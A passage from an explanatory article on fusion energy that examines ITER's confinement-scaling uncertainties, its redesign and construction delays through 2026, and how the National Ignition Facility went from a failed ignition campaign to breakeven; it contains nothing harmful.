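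In practice, the operators would probably have to add heating just to stay in H-mode. Campbell's formula gives about 49 megawatts as the power needed to enter H-mode, but the weakened plasma would lose only about 37 megawatts. Using all 73 megawatts of the heating planned in 2000 would raise fusion power to about 270 megawatts, but the gain would still be just under 4.

A shortfall of this size is within the stated uncertainty. *ITER Physics Basis* gives a 95 per cent range from 20 per cent below the prediction to 25 per cent above it, assuming a power law is the right kind of formula. Other kinds of formula fit the same data about as well, and allowing for them widened the range for the first design to 3.5–8 seconds.

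### How far ITER lies outside the data

ITER's major radius is about twice that of JET or JT-60U, and its predicted confinement time is four to seven times that of JET's record 1997 plasma, depending on how one calculates JET's value. Only 255 of the 1,310 entries used to fit the IPB98(y,2) confinement scaling come from JET and JT-60U. ASDEX, a much smaller tokamak, supplied 431.

Larger tokamaks in the database also usually carry larger currents and receive more heating, so a regression cannot cleanly separate the effects of size, current and heating. It can fit the data almost equally well with a larger exponent for size and a smaller one for current, or the reverse.

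ITER continues the trend of existing tokamaks, with size, current and power all increasing together, so different sets of exponents can give similar predictions for it. Its first design was more than four standard deviations from the average of the data in only one direction, the one along which existing tokamaks already varied most. The individual exponents matter much more to a designer who wants to use a stronger magnetic field to make the machine smaller, as the builders of the compact SPARC tokamak have done.

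The prediction also depends on which data are used. The ITER team fitted five versions of the 1998 law to different subsets, and the predictions for the first design ranged from 4.9 to 6.0 seconds, with IPB98(y,2) giving the lowest. In most tests, removing one tokamak from the data or changing its results by 10 per cent shifted the prediction by less than 20 per cent.

A single exponent may also fail to hold over the whole range. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*, cite a test on the small tokamak ST40, where confinement time rose roughly as the 2.3rd power of the magnetic field up to 0.8 tesla, then hardly rose in stronger fields. A power law fitted only to the weaker fields would have badly overestimated confinement time in the stronger ones.

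### Treating small tokamaks as scale models

Tokamak researchers use scaled experiments, much as engineers test small models of aircraft in wind tunnels. The equations for plasma turbulence depend mainly on a few ratios without units. One is the radius of the circles that nuclei trace around field lines, divided by the radius of the plasma. Another is the plasma's pressure divided by the magnetic pressure, and a third measures how often particles collide. Two plasmas with the same shape and the same ratios should behave as scaled copies of each other, with confinement times inversely proportional to their magnetic field strengths.

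Experiments on JET and the American tokamak DIII-D tested this. JET's plasma had a radius of 0.97 metres and a field of 1.07 tesla, while DIII-D's had a radius of 0.56 metres and a field of 2.10 tesla. The confinement times were 0.20 seconds in JET and 0.10 seconds in DIII-D. Confinement time multiplied by field was therefore 0.21 in both machines, as the theory requires.

Existing tokamaks can match ITER's pressure and collision ratios, but their nuclei circle magnetic field lines at a larger radius, called the gyroradius, relative to the size of the plasma. In comparable conditions, JET's ratio of gyroradius to plasma size was 4.6 times that of the first ITER design. Experimenters therefore vary this ratio within one machine and extrapolate to ITER. How confinement changes with the ratio depends on the size of the turbulent eddies. It follows Bohm's rule if the eddies are as wide as the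 plasma, and gyro-Bohm scaling, which favours large machines, if they are about as small as the gyroradius.

L-mode plasmas roughly followed Bohm scaling, and H-mode plasmas roughly followed gyro-Bohm scaling. The H-mode result supported ITER's design, but the numerical predictions were very uncertain. For the first design, JET's experiments implied a confinement time of 6.4 ± 3 seconds, while DIII-D's implied 28 ± 18 seconds. Each machine had varied the ratio of ion gyroradius to plasma radius by less than a factor of two, so extrapolating to ITER's scale turned a small error in the measured exponent into a large error in the prediction.

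A version of the 1998 law implies that confinement worsens noticeably as plasma pressure rises relative to magnetic pressure, but dedicated experiments on JET and DIII-D found little effect. Correlations between quantities in the database used to fit the law may explain the difference. *Assessment of the baseline scenario at q95 ~ 3 for ITER* (Sips, 2018) analysed steady plasmas similar to those planned for ITER. Confinement varied with the size of the nuclei's circular orbits relative to the plasma much as IPB98(y,2) predicts, but it depended more favourably on pressure and collisions than the law predicts.

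### The dispute of 1996

Michael Kotschenreuther and William Dorland, physicists at the University of Texas, thought the scaling laws might fail at ITER's size. With colleagues at Princeton, they had built a model of heat loss from simulations of turbulence. *Quantitative predictions of tokamak energy confinement from first-principles simulations with kinetic effects* (Kotschenreuther, Dorland and colleagues, 1995) compared the model with measurements from TFTR. In 1996 the group applied it to the first ITER design.

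The model describes the turbulence that, in a strongly heated plasma, keeps the temperature gradient nearly fixed relative to the local temperature. Multiplying this relative gradient by the major radius gives a dimensionless number. In H-mode, this number stays close to a critical value, so the central temperature is proportional to the temperature near the edge. Kotschenreuther, Dorland and colleagues, in *First Principles Calculations of Tokamak Energy Transport*, reported that the model's average gradients were 1.08 times the measured ones in four large tokamaks, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

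ITER's predicted performance then depended on the thin insulating layer at the edge of an H-mode plasma. The group argued that the layer's thickness grows with the radius of the circles that nuclei trace around magnetic field lines, which would be unusually small compared with ITER's plasma. An instability limits how steeply pressure can rise across the layer, so a relatively thin layer would support only a low edge temperature. In one example, the edge could reach only 0.3 keV. ITER needed about 15 keV at the centre, 50 times as much, which would require an average normalised gradient of 12. Gradients that steep were typical of L-mode plasmas, which lose heat faster. The calculated confinement time was about 3.4 seconds, compared with about 6 from the scaling laws, and the group warned that L-mode confinement would mean a gain of about 1.

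*Science* reported the work in December 1996, and television networks and newspapers then covered it. Fusion Program Notes' *Media Event* (1996) collects the replies. Marshall Rosenbluth, ITER's chief scientist, called the theory "a remarkable intellectual achievement". Anne Davies, who ran the US fusion programme, was still fairly confident that ITER would ignite. Geoffrey Cordey of JET, who chaired ITER's confinement experts, called the model's fits to data "statistically questionable". David Baldwin of General Atomics objected that the model left out heat loss through electrons and failed at the edge of the plasma. The group did include an estimate of electron losses but conceded that nobody could calculate the height of the temperature step at the edge.

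The ITER team compared two versions of the Texas model with nine other models, using up to 55 plasmas from four tokamaks. The later version and the Multi-Mode model both matched the measured heat content, excluding the edge, to within about 24 per cent overall. But Multi-Mode predicted about three times as much fusion power for ITER as the later Texas version did, and the data from existing machines could not be used to determine which was right.

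The assumed edge temperature mattered just as much. Raising it from 2 to 4 keV roughly quadrupled the fusion power in models like the Texas one. With a 4 keV edge and 100 megawatts of outside heating, every model except an early version of the Texas one gave at least 1,000 megawatts of fusion power, a gain of at least 10. Using another model, Qiang, Singer and Levinson (1997) found in *Application of a Calibrated Tokamak Transport Model to ITER Ignition Studies* that ITER could sustain its own burn if impurities did not radiate too much heat.

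More complete simulations then showed that the original model overestimated the turbulence. Turbulence generates flows that break up its eddies, and the model's simplified fluid equations damped these flows too strongly. For a given flow of heat, the model predicted a temperature gradient 20 to 33 per cent too low. Since fusion power grows as the square of the temperature, the correction could at least double ITER's predicted output.

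The Texas group was therefore probably too pessimistic about the centre of the plasma, but its argument about the edge was harder to dismiss. The confinement time it predicted was only just below the official range of 3.5 to 8 seconds, and the ITER team expected a gain above 6 even at the bottom of that range. So the two sides disagreed not only about the confinement time but also about how much fusion such a plasma would produce.

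### A smaller machine with a lower goal

The pressure to shrink ITER came mainly from its cost. In January 1996, eleven months before the headlines about turbulence, a panel of advisers to the US president proposed a project costing about half of ITER's estimated $10 billion. Fusion Program Notes reports that the proposal caused serious friction with the other partners. By 2000 the designers had drawn up a smaller machine with a lower goal.

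| | First design | Design of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Major radius | 8.1 metres | 6.2 metres |
| Magnetic field | 5.7 tesla | 5.3 tesla |
| Plasma current | 21 million amperes | 15 million amperes |
| Fusion power | 1,500 megawatts | 400 megawatts |
| Goal | Ignition | Gain of at least 10 |
| Confinement time from IPB98(y,2) | 4.9 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

Fear of poor confinement would have been a reason to make ITER larger. The lower goal did make the physics easier, because a gain of 10 requires only two thirds of the triple product that ignition requires. But the designers still relied on IPB98(y,2), so the redesign did not resolve the doubts about extrapolating it.

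The requirement became that the design "should not" preclude ignition. Campbell calculated that a gain of 50 might be possible with the current raised to 17 million amperes and either better confinement than the law predicts or a higher density than tokamaks normally reach.

### Metal walls and the revision of 2021

The law does not account for wall material, and the walls of the tokamaks in the 1998 database differed from the metal walls planned for ITER. The larger tokamaks mostly had walls of light elements such as carbon, which are relatively harmless when they enter the plasma, while several of the smaller ones had walls of heavier elements. If the lighter elements improved confinement, the fitted effect of size may include some of that benefit. JET and the German tokamak ASDEX Upgrade later switched to metal walls, which gave researchers data from conditions closer to ITER's.

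Geert Verdoolaege and colleagues added these results to the database in 2021 and derived new laws, known as ITPA20. In the version fitted to ITER-like plasmas, confinement time grows only slightly faster than in proportion to the major radius, rather than nearly as its square. A stronger dependence on current offsets much of the difference, which is possible because size and current rise together in the database. The predicted confinement time for ITER is somewhat shorter than under the 1998 law, and even a modest reduction matters at a gain of 10.

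Conditions at the edge of the plasma may account for some of the scatter around the standard scaling laws. *The effect of separatrix density and PFC material on H-mode confinement* (2024) examines the wall material and the density at the plasma's outer boundary, neither of which appears in IPB98(y,2). A formula fitted only to ASDEX Upgrade data came within about 14 per cent of the measured confinement at six moments in two DIII-D plasmas. This agreement is encouraging, but DIII-D is similar in size to ASDEX Upgrade, so two of its plasmas provide little evidence of how well the formula would work for ITER.

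### Newer ways of predicting confinement

Wang and colleagues tested whether machine learning could improve on the power law. They trained neural networks on the updated database, holding back groups of plasmas with extreme values of current, power, size and other quantities. An ordinary network made the best predictions within the range of its training data but became very unreliable in several of the held-back groups. They then used a power law for the overall trend and a network only to correct the remaining error. This version accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation within the normal range and 93 per cent in a combined test on extreme plasmas. They warn that no such correction can make up for machines or kinds of plasma missing from the data.

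A physics-based model has been slightly more accurate than an empirical scaling law in at least one direct comparison. *Elevating zero dimensional global scaling predictions to self-consistent theory-based simulations* (2023) reports a mean error of 19 per cent for its model, against 22 per cent for IPB98(y,2) on the same plasmas. The longest confinement time in the database it used is 1.2 seconds, a third of what ITER needs.

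*First global gyrokinetic profile predictions of ITER burning plasma* (2025) simulates ITER's planned plasma in much greater detail by combining two codes. GENE, a turbulence code, calculates how much heat escapes from a given plasma. Tango then adjusts the temperature and density across the plasma to balance the losses against the heating, and the two codes repeat these steps until the plasma stops changing. The simulations cover a broad region of the plasma at once and include disturbances of the magnetic field. Until recently, such calculations took too much computing power. Nearly thirty years after the dispute over ITER's first design, the paper describes predictions for ITER from faster, more approximate turbulence models as "rather uncertain".

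### The density limit

ITER's design also relies on a second empirical rule, the Greenwald limit, named after the MIT physicist Martin Greenwald. It gives the highest density at which a tokamak normally runs well:

n = I / (πa²),

with the density n in units of 10²⁰ per cubic metre, the current I in millions of amperes and the plasma radius a in metres. Above this density, plasmas tend to lose confinement or collapse. For ITER the limit is 15/(π × 4), or 1.19 × 10²⁰ per cubic metre. The planned density of 1.01 × 10²⁰ is 85 per cent of that. Campbell calculated that ITER could still reach a gain of 10 at about 70 per cent of the limit, though with less fusion power.

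Like the confinement laws, the Greenwald limit is empirical, and some tokamaks have exceeded it. By 1998 DIII-D had kept good H-mode confinement at densities up to about 1.5 times the limit by firing pellets of frozen fuel into the plasma. China's EAST tokamak has since reached 1.3 to 1.65 times the limit, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese tokamak achieves progress in high-density operation*. *EAST Tokamak Experiments Exceed Plasma Density Limit* (Yan, 2026) describes the operation as stable.

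The EAST team was testing a theory that links the density limit to how the plasma interacts with the wall. The theory predicts a "density-free" regime in which the usual limit no longer applies, and the team says its measurements agree closely. If ITER can reach that regime, one of Campbell's routes to a gain of 50 could open, because fusion power grows as the square of the density at a given temperature. The denser plasma would also have to hold its heat well enough to stay hot, which stable operation above the limit does not guarantee.

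## Building ITER: the schedule since 2006

Nobody can check the predictions for ITER's plasma until the machine runs. In 2006 the plan was to start it in 2016, and the date is now 2034. Manufacturing faults, management problems and licensing caused nearly all of the delay, and plasma physics caused very little.

### Goal and origins

ITER's main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of plasma heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. Both powers are a quarter higher than in the design of 2000, so the gain is still 10. A later goal is a gain of 5 in continuous operation. ITER will not generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *ITER delays revision of project's timeline* (2023) gives its electricity use as perhaps 300 megawatts, on top of the plasma heating.

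The project goes back to the Geneva summit of 1985, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev resolved to develop fusion energy. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the United States left in 1998 because of the €10 billion price and returned in 2003, after a redesign had halved the cost. In 2005, after an 18-month deadlock over the site, the partners chose Cadarache in southern France. In 2006 a treaty established the ITER Organization, whose members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

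### Four schedules

| Schedule | First plasma or start of research | Years away at the time | D-T operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | – | About €5 billion |
| 2011–12 | 2019, then 2020 | 8 | – | About €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 2035 | – |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 2039 | €5 billion more |

Physics World gives deuterium-tritium dates only for the last two schedules and no separate cost for 2016. Its €5 billion figure comes from the 2001 redesign and its €15 billion figure from 2010. At the July 2024 press conference, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, would not give a new total because the members contribute mostly components rather than money. Soha's *Nga mang "báu vật công nghệ" dài 33km, phục vụ công trình* (2026) puts the total at €23.6 billion, but takes the figure from another news outlet.

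ITER's start of operation was ten years away in 2006 and still ten years away in 2024, a delay of 18 years. That figure slightly overstates the slippage, because the machine due to start in 2034 will be much more complete than the one planned for 2025.

The D-T date is a better guide. Between 2016 and 2024 it slipped from 2035 to 2039, half a year per calendar year. If it kept slipping at that rate, D-T operation would begin in 2054. But two schedules are too few for a reliable extrapolation, and the date has not moved since 2024. The goal of a gain of 10 is planned for 2044, five years after D-T operation is due to begin.

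### Components from seven members

ITER's members supply about 90 per cent of the machine as components instead of paying money, according to *Status of ITER*, by the ITER scientists Abreu and Pitts (2026). The European Union's overall share is five elevenths, and each of the other six members has one eleventh.

This arrangement splits even single assemblies between countries. Nine modules, each covering 40 degrees of the ring, will form the core of the tokamak. Each module contains a thermal shield, one sector of the vacuum vessel made in South Korea or Europe, and two magnet coils made in Europe or Japan. Japan, Europe and Russia make different parts of the divertor, and a Chinese-led group puts them together. One late or faulty part can therefore delay an assembly even when several other countries have finished their parts.

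The vacuum vessel's sectors, for example, took many years to make. Herald Business' *HD Hyundai Heavy's fusion reactor heart enters final assembly* reports that the Korean shipbuilder won a contract for two sectors in 2010 and took over two of Europe's in 2016. It had delivered all four by 2024. Europe's last sector arrived on 2 October 2026, after 16 years of manufacturing, according to OKdiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026).

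Sharing the work also had advantages. ITER's strongest magnets needed almost 700 tonnes of niobium-tin superconducting wire, which would have taken nearly 50 years to make at the pre-project world output of about 15 tonnes a year. Pietro Barabaschi, in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, describes how nine suppliers working for six members raised output to as much as 100 tonnes a year and finished in about eight years.

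ITER (2024) attributes the delay to the pandemic, overly optimistic planning, the difficulty of making components that nobody had made before, and quality problems in design, manufacturing and "project culture". It does not list the sharing of work as a cause. In 2014, an independent report had already described the project as being in "a malaise" and recommended a management overhaul.

### Sectors that did not fit and pipes that cracked

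In May 2022 the assembly team lowered the first complete module into the tokamak pit. The edges of its vessel sector, which had to be welded to the neighbouring sectors, were the wrong shape. Abreu and Pitts write that inspectors had already identified these deviations. The project concluded that welding the sectors in place would be too difficult only after it had installed the module. Installing a sector already known to be out of shape was a management failure, in addition to the engineering failure in its manufacture.

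The team lifted the module out of the pit in July 2023 and took about six months to dismantle it, according to CHIP's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026). Welders then added metal to the edges of the sectors, and portable milling machines cut them to shape. The team did not place a module in the pit again until April 2025, almost three years after the first attempt.

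The second fault was in the thermal shields, which sit between the vacuum vessel and the magnets. The magnets have to stay at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Helium flowing through pipes on the shields keeps the shields at about 80 degrees above absolute zero, so much less heat reaches the magnets. Inspectors found three leaks in one part of a shield. Chloride left near the welds had corroded the pipes, and stress in the metal had made them crack.

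Abreu and Pitts say the finished tokamak would not have worked if the fault had gone unnoticed. Workers replaced the cracked pipes and machined two millimetres off the panels near the welds to remove any remaining chloride. The shields of the cryostat, the vacuum chamber that encloses the tokamak, had the same problem. Some of these shields were already trapped behind other components, so the team is abandoning their old pipes and adding new ones.

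### The regulator and the pandemic

In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator halted assembly because of concerns about radiation shielding. Physics World calls the halt brief, but the regulator still has to authorise welding the vessel sectors together. Barabaschi said in 2025 that authorisation required two sets of safety documents. ITER had submitted the one on radiation protection and the tokamak's supports, and planned to submit the one on the vessel in 2026.

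Barabaschi's team also now plans to prove the programme's safety in stages rather than all at once. In the first phase of D-T operation, ITER will produce about 3 × 10²⁵ neutrons, 1 per cent of the number planned for its lifetime. That is equivalent to about 47 hours at 500 megawatts, or some 420 full pulses. The results will support the safety case for the second phase. ITER (2026) announced in June that the regulator had agreed to exempt the vessel from French rules for pressure equipment, which should save time and money.

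The pandemic closed factories, delayed shipping and made it harder to inspect components. ITER has acknowledged since October 2020 that it could not meet the 2025 date. But the start of operation had already slipped from 2016 to 2025 before the pandemic, half of the total delay since 2006. The pandemic may have let some faults through by disrupting quality control, but it doesn't explain why the project installed a module with a fault that inspectors had already found.

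### The change from beryllium to tungsten

One major change in the 2024 schedule did come from physics. ITER's designers had planned to line the vessel with beryllium, a light metal that melts at 1,287 °C. They have now chosen tungsten, which melts at 3,422 °C.

Beryllium wears away quickly, traps tritium and is toxic. Researchers also better understood its behavior in a disruption, the sudden collapse of the plasma's current. Beryllium can bridge gaps in the wall, and the resulting electromagnetic forces could destroy a component in a single event. Power-plant designs also usually use tungsten, so ITER's results will be more useful to plant builders.

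However, tungsten radiates so much heat that ITER's plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much of it as of beryllium. The team has added a system for coating the walls with boron and raised the planned microwave heating for D-T operation from 20 to 60 megawatts. Barabaschi reports that simulations and experiments on other tokamaks have found no "show-stoppers" so far, although the plasma has less margin at low heating power. This adds to the uncertainty about confinement with metal walls, which only experiments on ITER can settle.

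The new wall also required extra engineering, because manufacturers had already finished more than half of the steel blocks that support it and engineers had to adjust the thickness of the wall panels to fit them. But the change probably explains little of the delay, since the ITER Council was considering it in June 2023, nearly three years after ITER had admitted that it would miss its 2025 date. Abreu and Pitts expect the change to simplify assembly and avoid an expensive replacement of the wall later.

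The evidence for tungsten walls had become much stronger since construction began, and the delay gave ITER's designers time to act on it. Few other physics problems could have slowed the project so far, because ITER has never made a plasma. Its confinement could still be worse than expected after 2034, and that physics problem would then delay the schedule.

### What will start in 2034

ITER has responded to criticism of the nine-year delay by saying that the first plasma planned for 2025 would have had little value. It would have been a short test in hydrogen with a current of 100,000 amperes, less than 1 per cent of the full 15 million. Barabaschi called it "rather symbolic". The machine would have lacked its divertor and the blocks that shield the vessel, and four more stages of assembly and operation would have followed.

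Under the new plan, those components will be in place from the start. Researchers will run hydrogen and deuterium plasmas for 27 months and finish with long pulses at full current. They will then spend almost three years on further assembly and testing before using tritium. ITER compares the two schedules by what the machine could do under each.

| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule | Delay |
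|---|---|---|---|
| First plasma or start of research | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years |
| Deuterium fusion | About 2035 | 2035 | About none |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| D-T operation | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

This is a reasonable defence. The project has recovered some of the lost time by dropping a test of little scientific value, and useful research has been delayed by closer to three or four years than nine. But ITER's own earlier schedules gave first plasma the most prominence of any milestone.

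A more complete first machine also has a drawback, because a fault that appears in 2034 could take longer to repair. Even a symbolic plasma would have tested the magnets, cooling and vacuum together while some components were still missing and the rest were easier to reach. ITER has tried to reduce the risk by testing some magnet coils before installation, allowing more time for commissioning, and starting with a temporary wall that has no cooling water to leak.

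### Construction up to late 2026

Assembly has gone much better since the repairs. On 25 and 26 November 2026, the team installed the seventh of the nine modules, the first that had to fit between two modules already in place (Luo, 2026, *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*). The module weighed about 1,100 tonnes and swung by 10 to 15 millimetres as cranes lowered it 30 metres, with gaps as narrow as 48 millimetres on either side.

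Preparing and installing a vacuum vessel module took 18 months in 2021. One of the first two modules installed after the repairs took 6.5 months. The seventh took about 5.3 months, according to ITHome's *全球最大“人造太阳”第 7 个真空室模块吊装就位，安装进度超四分之三*. All the remaining large parts of the core are on site, and the team expects to install the last two modules by the second quarter of 2027. The earlier target was December 2027, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

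Tests of the magnet coils began in May 2026. Between August and October, engineers cooled a second coil to 4 degrees above absolute zero and ran 34,000 amperes through it, half its operating current. *«Искусственное солнце» всё ближе к запуску* (2026) reports that the coil changed shape as their models had predicted. The test was encouraging but partial, because the force a coil exerts on itself grows as the square of the current, so at half current it was only about a quarter of what it will be at full current.

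Barabaschi gives a schedule index of 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, meaning the ITER team completed as much work as planned, and a cost index of 1.1, meaning the work cost less than planned. Both indices compare ITER with the schedule it drew up in 2024, so they do not count the earlier delay.

By late 2026 assembly was about six months ahead of that schedule, but CHIP reports that the dates of 2034 and 2039 had not changed. Most of the time until 2034 is for work that starts once the modules are in place. Welders have to join all nine vessel sectors at the same time. Other teams then have to install 440 shield blocks, 54 divertor units and 18 kilometres of cable inside the vessel before the cryostat closes in March 2033. Commissioning will take another 18 months, including six months in reserve.

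According to Soha, the reactor complex is about 85 per cent complete after 20 years. At that average pace, the remaining work would take about three and a half years, but the schedule allows almost eight.

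## The National Ignition Facility: missed ignition in 2012, ignition in 2022

The first machine to reach scientific breakeven was a laser, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore, which fires 192 beams at a target containing a fuel capsule two millimetres wide. It opened in 2009, and ignition was originally due in 2010. By the end of 2012 its best shot had released 2.5 kilojoules of fusion energy, little more than a thousandth of the energy the laser could deliver. In December 2022 a shot released about 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 1.5.

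### How laser light compresses the fuel

NIF uses indirect drive, in which the laser heats a metal enclosure, called a hohlraum, instead of the fuel capsule. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024) describes the target that reached breakeven. Its hohlraum is a gold-lined uranium cylinder 11 millimetres tall and 6.4 millimetres wide. The beams enter through a hole at each end and strike the inner wall, which heats to about 3 million degrees and fills the cylinder with X-rays. A diamond capsule hangs in the middle, containing a 65-micrometre-thick layer of frozen deuterium and tritium (D-T) around a centre of D-T vapour.

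The X-rays blow off the outside of the capsule, and the recoil drives the rest inward at up to 400 kilometres per second. At that speed, the 220 micrograms of frozen fuel have a kinetic energy of ½ × (2.2 × 10⁻⁷ kg) × (4 × 10⁵ m/s)², or about 18 kilojoules, which is less than 1 per cent of the laser's energy.

When the fuel reaches the centre it stops, and its motion turns into pressure and heat. The cold fuel is compressed to 1,000 to 2,000 times its original density, and the vapour inside it reaches a temperature of 4 to 6 keV. This hot spot contains only about a tenth of the fuel, which saves energy because the rest can stay cold until the burn reaches it. If the hot spot is dense enough to stop most of the helium nuclei it produces, they heat it further and the burn spreads outward. Most of the fusion happens within about a ten-billionth of a second, before the capsule blows apart.

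### Weapons research and larger lasers

NIF's main purpose is nuclear weapons research. The United States stopped testing these weapons underground around the end of the Cold War and lost its main source of data on how they behave. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) describes how NIF reproduces some of the conditions of a nuclear explosion so that researchers can check the computer models used to assess ageing warheads. This weapons work probably helps explain why the government kept funding the facility through a decade without ignition.

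Livermore scientists had been thinking about laser fusion since the laser was invented in 1960. One of them, John Nuckolls, published a scheme for compressing fuel with lasers in 1972. The scheme originally had the light strike the fuel capsule directly. Livermore's laser programme began with a proposal for a 10-kilojoule machine, but NIF was designed to deliver 1.8 megajoules, 180 times as much.

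Two earlier lasers, Shiva and Nova, showed some of the difficulties. Shiva delivered 10.2 kilojoules of infrared light in 1977, but its capsules compressed badly because the light accelerated electrons in the plasma, which heated the fuel too early and made it harder to compress. Nova, in operation by 1986, could convert its light to ultraviolet but delivered only 40 kilojoules when it did. NIF makes the same conversion, which reduces 4 megajoules of infrared light to about 2 of ultraviolet.

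### The first ignition campaign

NIF began firing at capsules with a full layer of D-T fuel in June 2011. Each laser pulse started with several billionths of a second at low power, called the foot, before rising to its peak. A weak foot heats the fuel very little, so the implosion can squeeze it harder. The implosion was meant to shrink the capsule's inner radius by a factor of 30 to 35.

Such strong compression leaves little room for asymmetry. A capsule with an inner radius of 930 micrometres would shrink to about 27 micrometres. If one side moved just 1 per cent faster than the other, that side would end up 9 micrometres ahead, a third of the final radius.

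The best of these shots produced 2.5 kilojoules, and NIF needed over 700 times as much to break even. *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams, 2022) attributes the shortfall to several causes that made one another worse.

Some of the laser light scattered back out of the hohlraum instead of heating it. The designers had filled the hohlraum with helium to keep wall plasma out of the beams' path, but the light set off waves in the plasma that caused the scattering. The inner beams lost the most light, so the X-rays pushed harder on some parts of the capsule than on others, and this imbalance changed during the pulse.

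Small flaws in the capsule also grew as it imploded. Thin, hot plasma pushing on a denser shell is unstable, like a layer of oil underneath water, and any bump gets bigger. Pits in the surface seeded bumps, as did the membrane that held the capsule in place, although it was only 45 nanometres thick. The glass tube used to fill the capsule caused a jet of capsule material to shoot into the hot spot.

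Capsule material cools the hot spot because heavier atoms radiate more strongly. Electrons passing a carbon nucleus emit about 36 times as much X-ray energy as those passing a hydrogen nucleus, which has one-sixth the charge. A little contamination can therefore remove much of the heat that the helium nuclei supply.

A later series of shots confirmed how much the surface flaws mattered. The team raised the laser power in the first billionth of a second, which slowed the growth of the flaws, and the yield roughly tripled while compression stayed fairly high.

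Livermore had also proposed a laser-fusion power plant called LIFE (Laser Inertial Fusion Energy), expecting NIF to achieve ignition. It abandoned the proposal after the campaign failed.

### Why the simulations had been too optimistic

NIF's designers knew that implosions could be unstable, but Abu-Shawareb and colleagues write that the instabilities did more damage than expected. One likely reason is that nobody had data from implosions on this scale. Nova's ultraviolet pulses carried about 1/45 as much energy as NIF's, so a simulation could match Nova's results and still be badly wrong about NIF.

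Simulating every relevant detail was also very difficult, because the hohlraum is 250,000 times as tall as the membrane is thick, and a 3D calculation that includes both needs enormous computing power. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) lists high-resolution 3D simulations, better models and better diagnostics among the advances since the first campaign.

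Even a good simulation needs data on the particular capsule's flaws and on how evenly the laser will fire. Variations in both made results hard to predict, though researchers could often explain them with simulations run after the shot (Abu-Shawareb, 2024).

### The recovery

The best yield grew more than 3,000-fold between 2012 and 2025. The last two rows of the table use figures from *Igniting the future*, a list compiled by IFPiLM, a Polish plasma institute.

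| Date | Main change | Fusion yield | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Plastic capsule, weak foot | 2.5 kJ | About 0.001 |
| About 2014 | Stronger foot | 25 kJ | 0.015 |
| 2017–18 | Diamond capsule, less gas in the hohlraum | About 50 kJ | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | Larger diamond capsule | 170 kJ | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | Smaller laser entrance holes, cleaner capsule | 1.37 MJ | 0.72 |
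| December 2022 | Thicker capsule, more laser energy | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 MJ of laser energy | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | Gradual tungsten doping | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 |

The team made its first big improvement by giving up some compression. In the "high-foot" shots, it used more laser power at the start of the pulse. The stronger first shock heated the fuel, so it compressed less, but the capsule's flaws grew more slowly. The yield rose tenfold, and for the first time the fusion energy was about equal to the energy the fuel had absorbed. Progress was then limited by uneven compression and by instabilities that returned at higher implosion speeds.

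The team next worked on reducing the scattering of laser light. Experiments from 2014 showed that a hohlraum with much less helium scattered far less light, and about 15 per cent more energy reached the capsule. But plasma from the hohlraum wall now had less gas to hold it back and could spread into the beams before the pulse ended.

Diamond capsules helped with this new problem. Diamond is more than three times as dense as the plastic, so a capsule of the same mass has a thinner shell and implodes in 7 to 8 billionths of a second instead of 12 to 16. The shorter implosion left the wall plasma less time to block the laser beams.

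The jet from the filling tube did more harm in diamond capsules, so engineers narrowed the tube, eventually from 5 micrometres to 2. When manufacturers made larger capsules, they found unexpected pits on the surface and voids inside. Larger capsules were still worth making because they absorb more of the X-rays. By early 2021 a design with a 15 per cent larger radius had produced 170 kilojoules, and helium nuclei were heating the fuel more than compression was.

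### August 2021: ignition without breakeven

On 8 August 2021 NIF produced 1.37 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.92 megajoules of laser light. The yield was eight times the previous record and more than twice what the team had expected. At the time, R&D World described the shot as being at the threshold of ignition. A year later, Abu-Shawareb and colleagues concluded that the shot had met nine versions of the Lawson criterion for ignition, but not the National Academies' definition.

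All nine criteria test, in different ways, whether fusion was heating the fuel faster than the fuel could cool. One is the ratio of the heat that helium nuclei have supplied by the peak of the burn to the heat in the hot spot. Helium carries a fifth of the fusion energy, and about half of that has arrived by the peak. In the August shot, helium had therefore supplied about a tenth of the 1,370 kilojoules of fusion energy, or 137 kilojoules. The hot spot held 55 kilojoules, so the ratio was 2.5. Simulations put the threshold for ignition at 1.4. The record shot of February 2021 had a ratio of 1.0.

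The Academies' definition compares the fusion energy with all the laser light that enters the target, so the input includes energy that never reaches the fuel. The gain of a single shot varies greatly depending on where one measures the input.

| Where the energy is measured | Input | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Laser light entering the hohlraum | 1,920 kJ | 0.72 |
| X-rays absorbed by the capsule | About 240 kJ | 5.8 |
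| Energy delivered to the fuel | About 18 kJ | 76 |

The fuel had ignited, but the hohlraum and capsule had lost too much energy for the whole target to break even. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues add that people had sometimes equated ignition with breakeven, partly because methods for identifying ignition directly were only about a decade old.

The result was also hard to repeat. Near-copies of the shot produced only a third to a half as much energy. For a series of five shots, Abu-Shawareb's 2024 paper attributes losses of about a factor of two to uneven compression and about a factor of five to mixing. The laser and the capsules varied only slightly from shot to shot, but the design had so little margin that slight variations could prevent ignition.

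### Why the yield rose so suddenly

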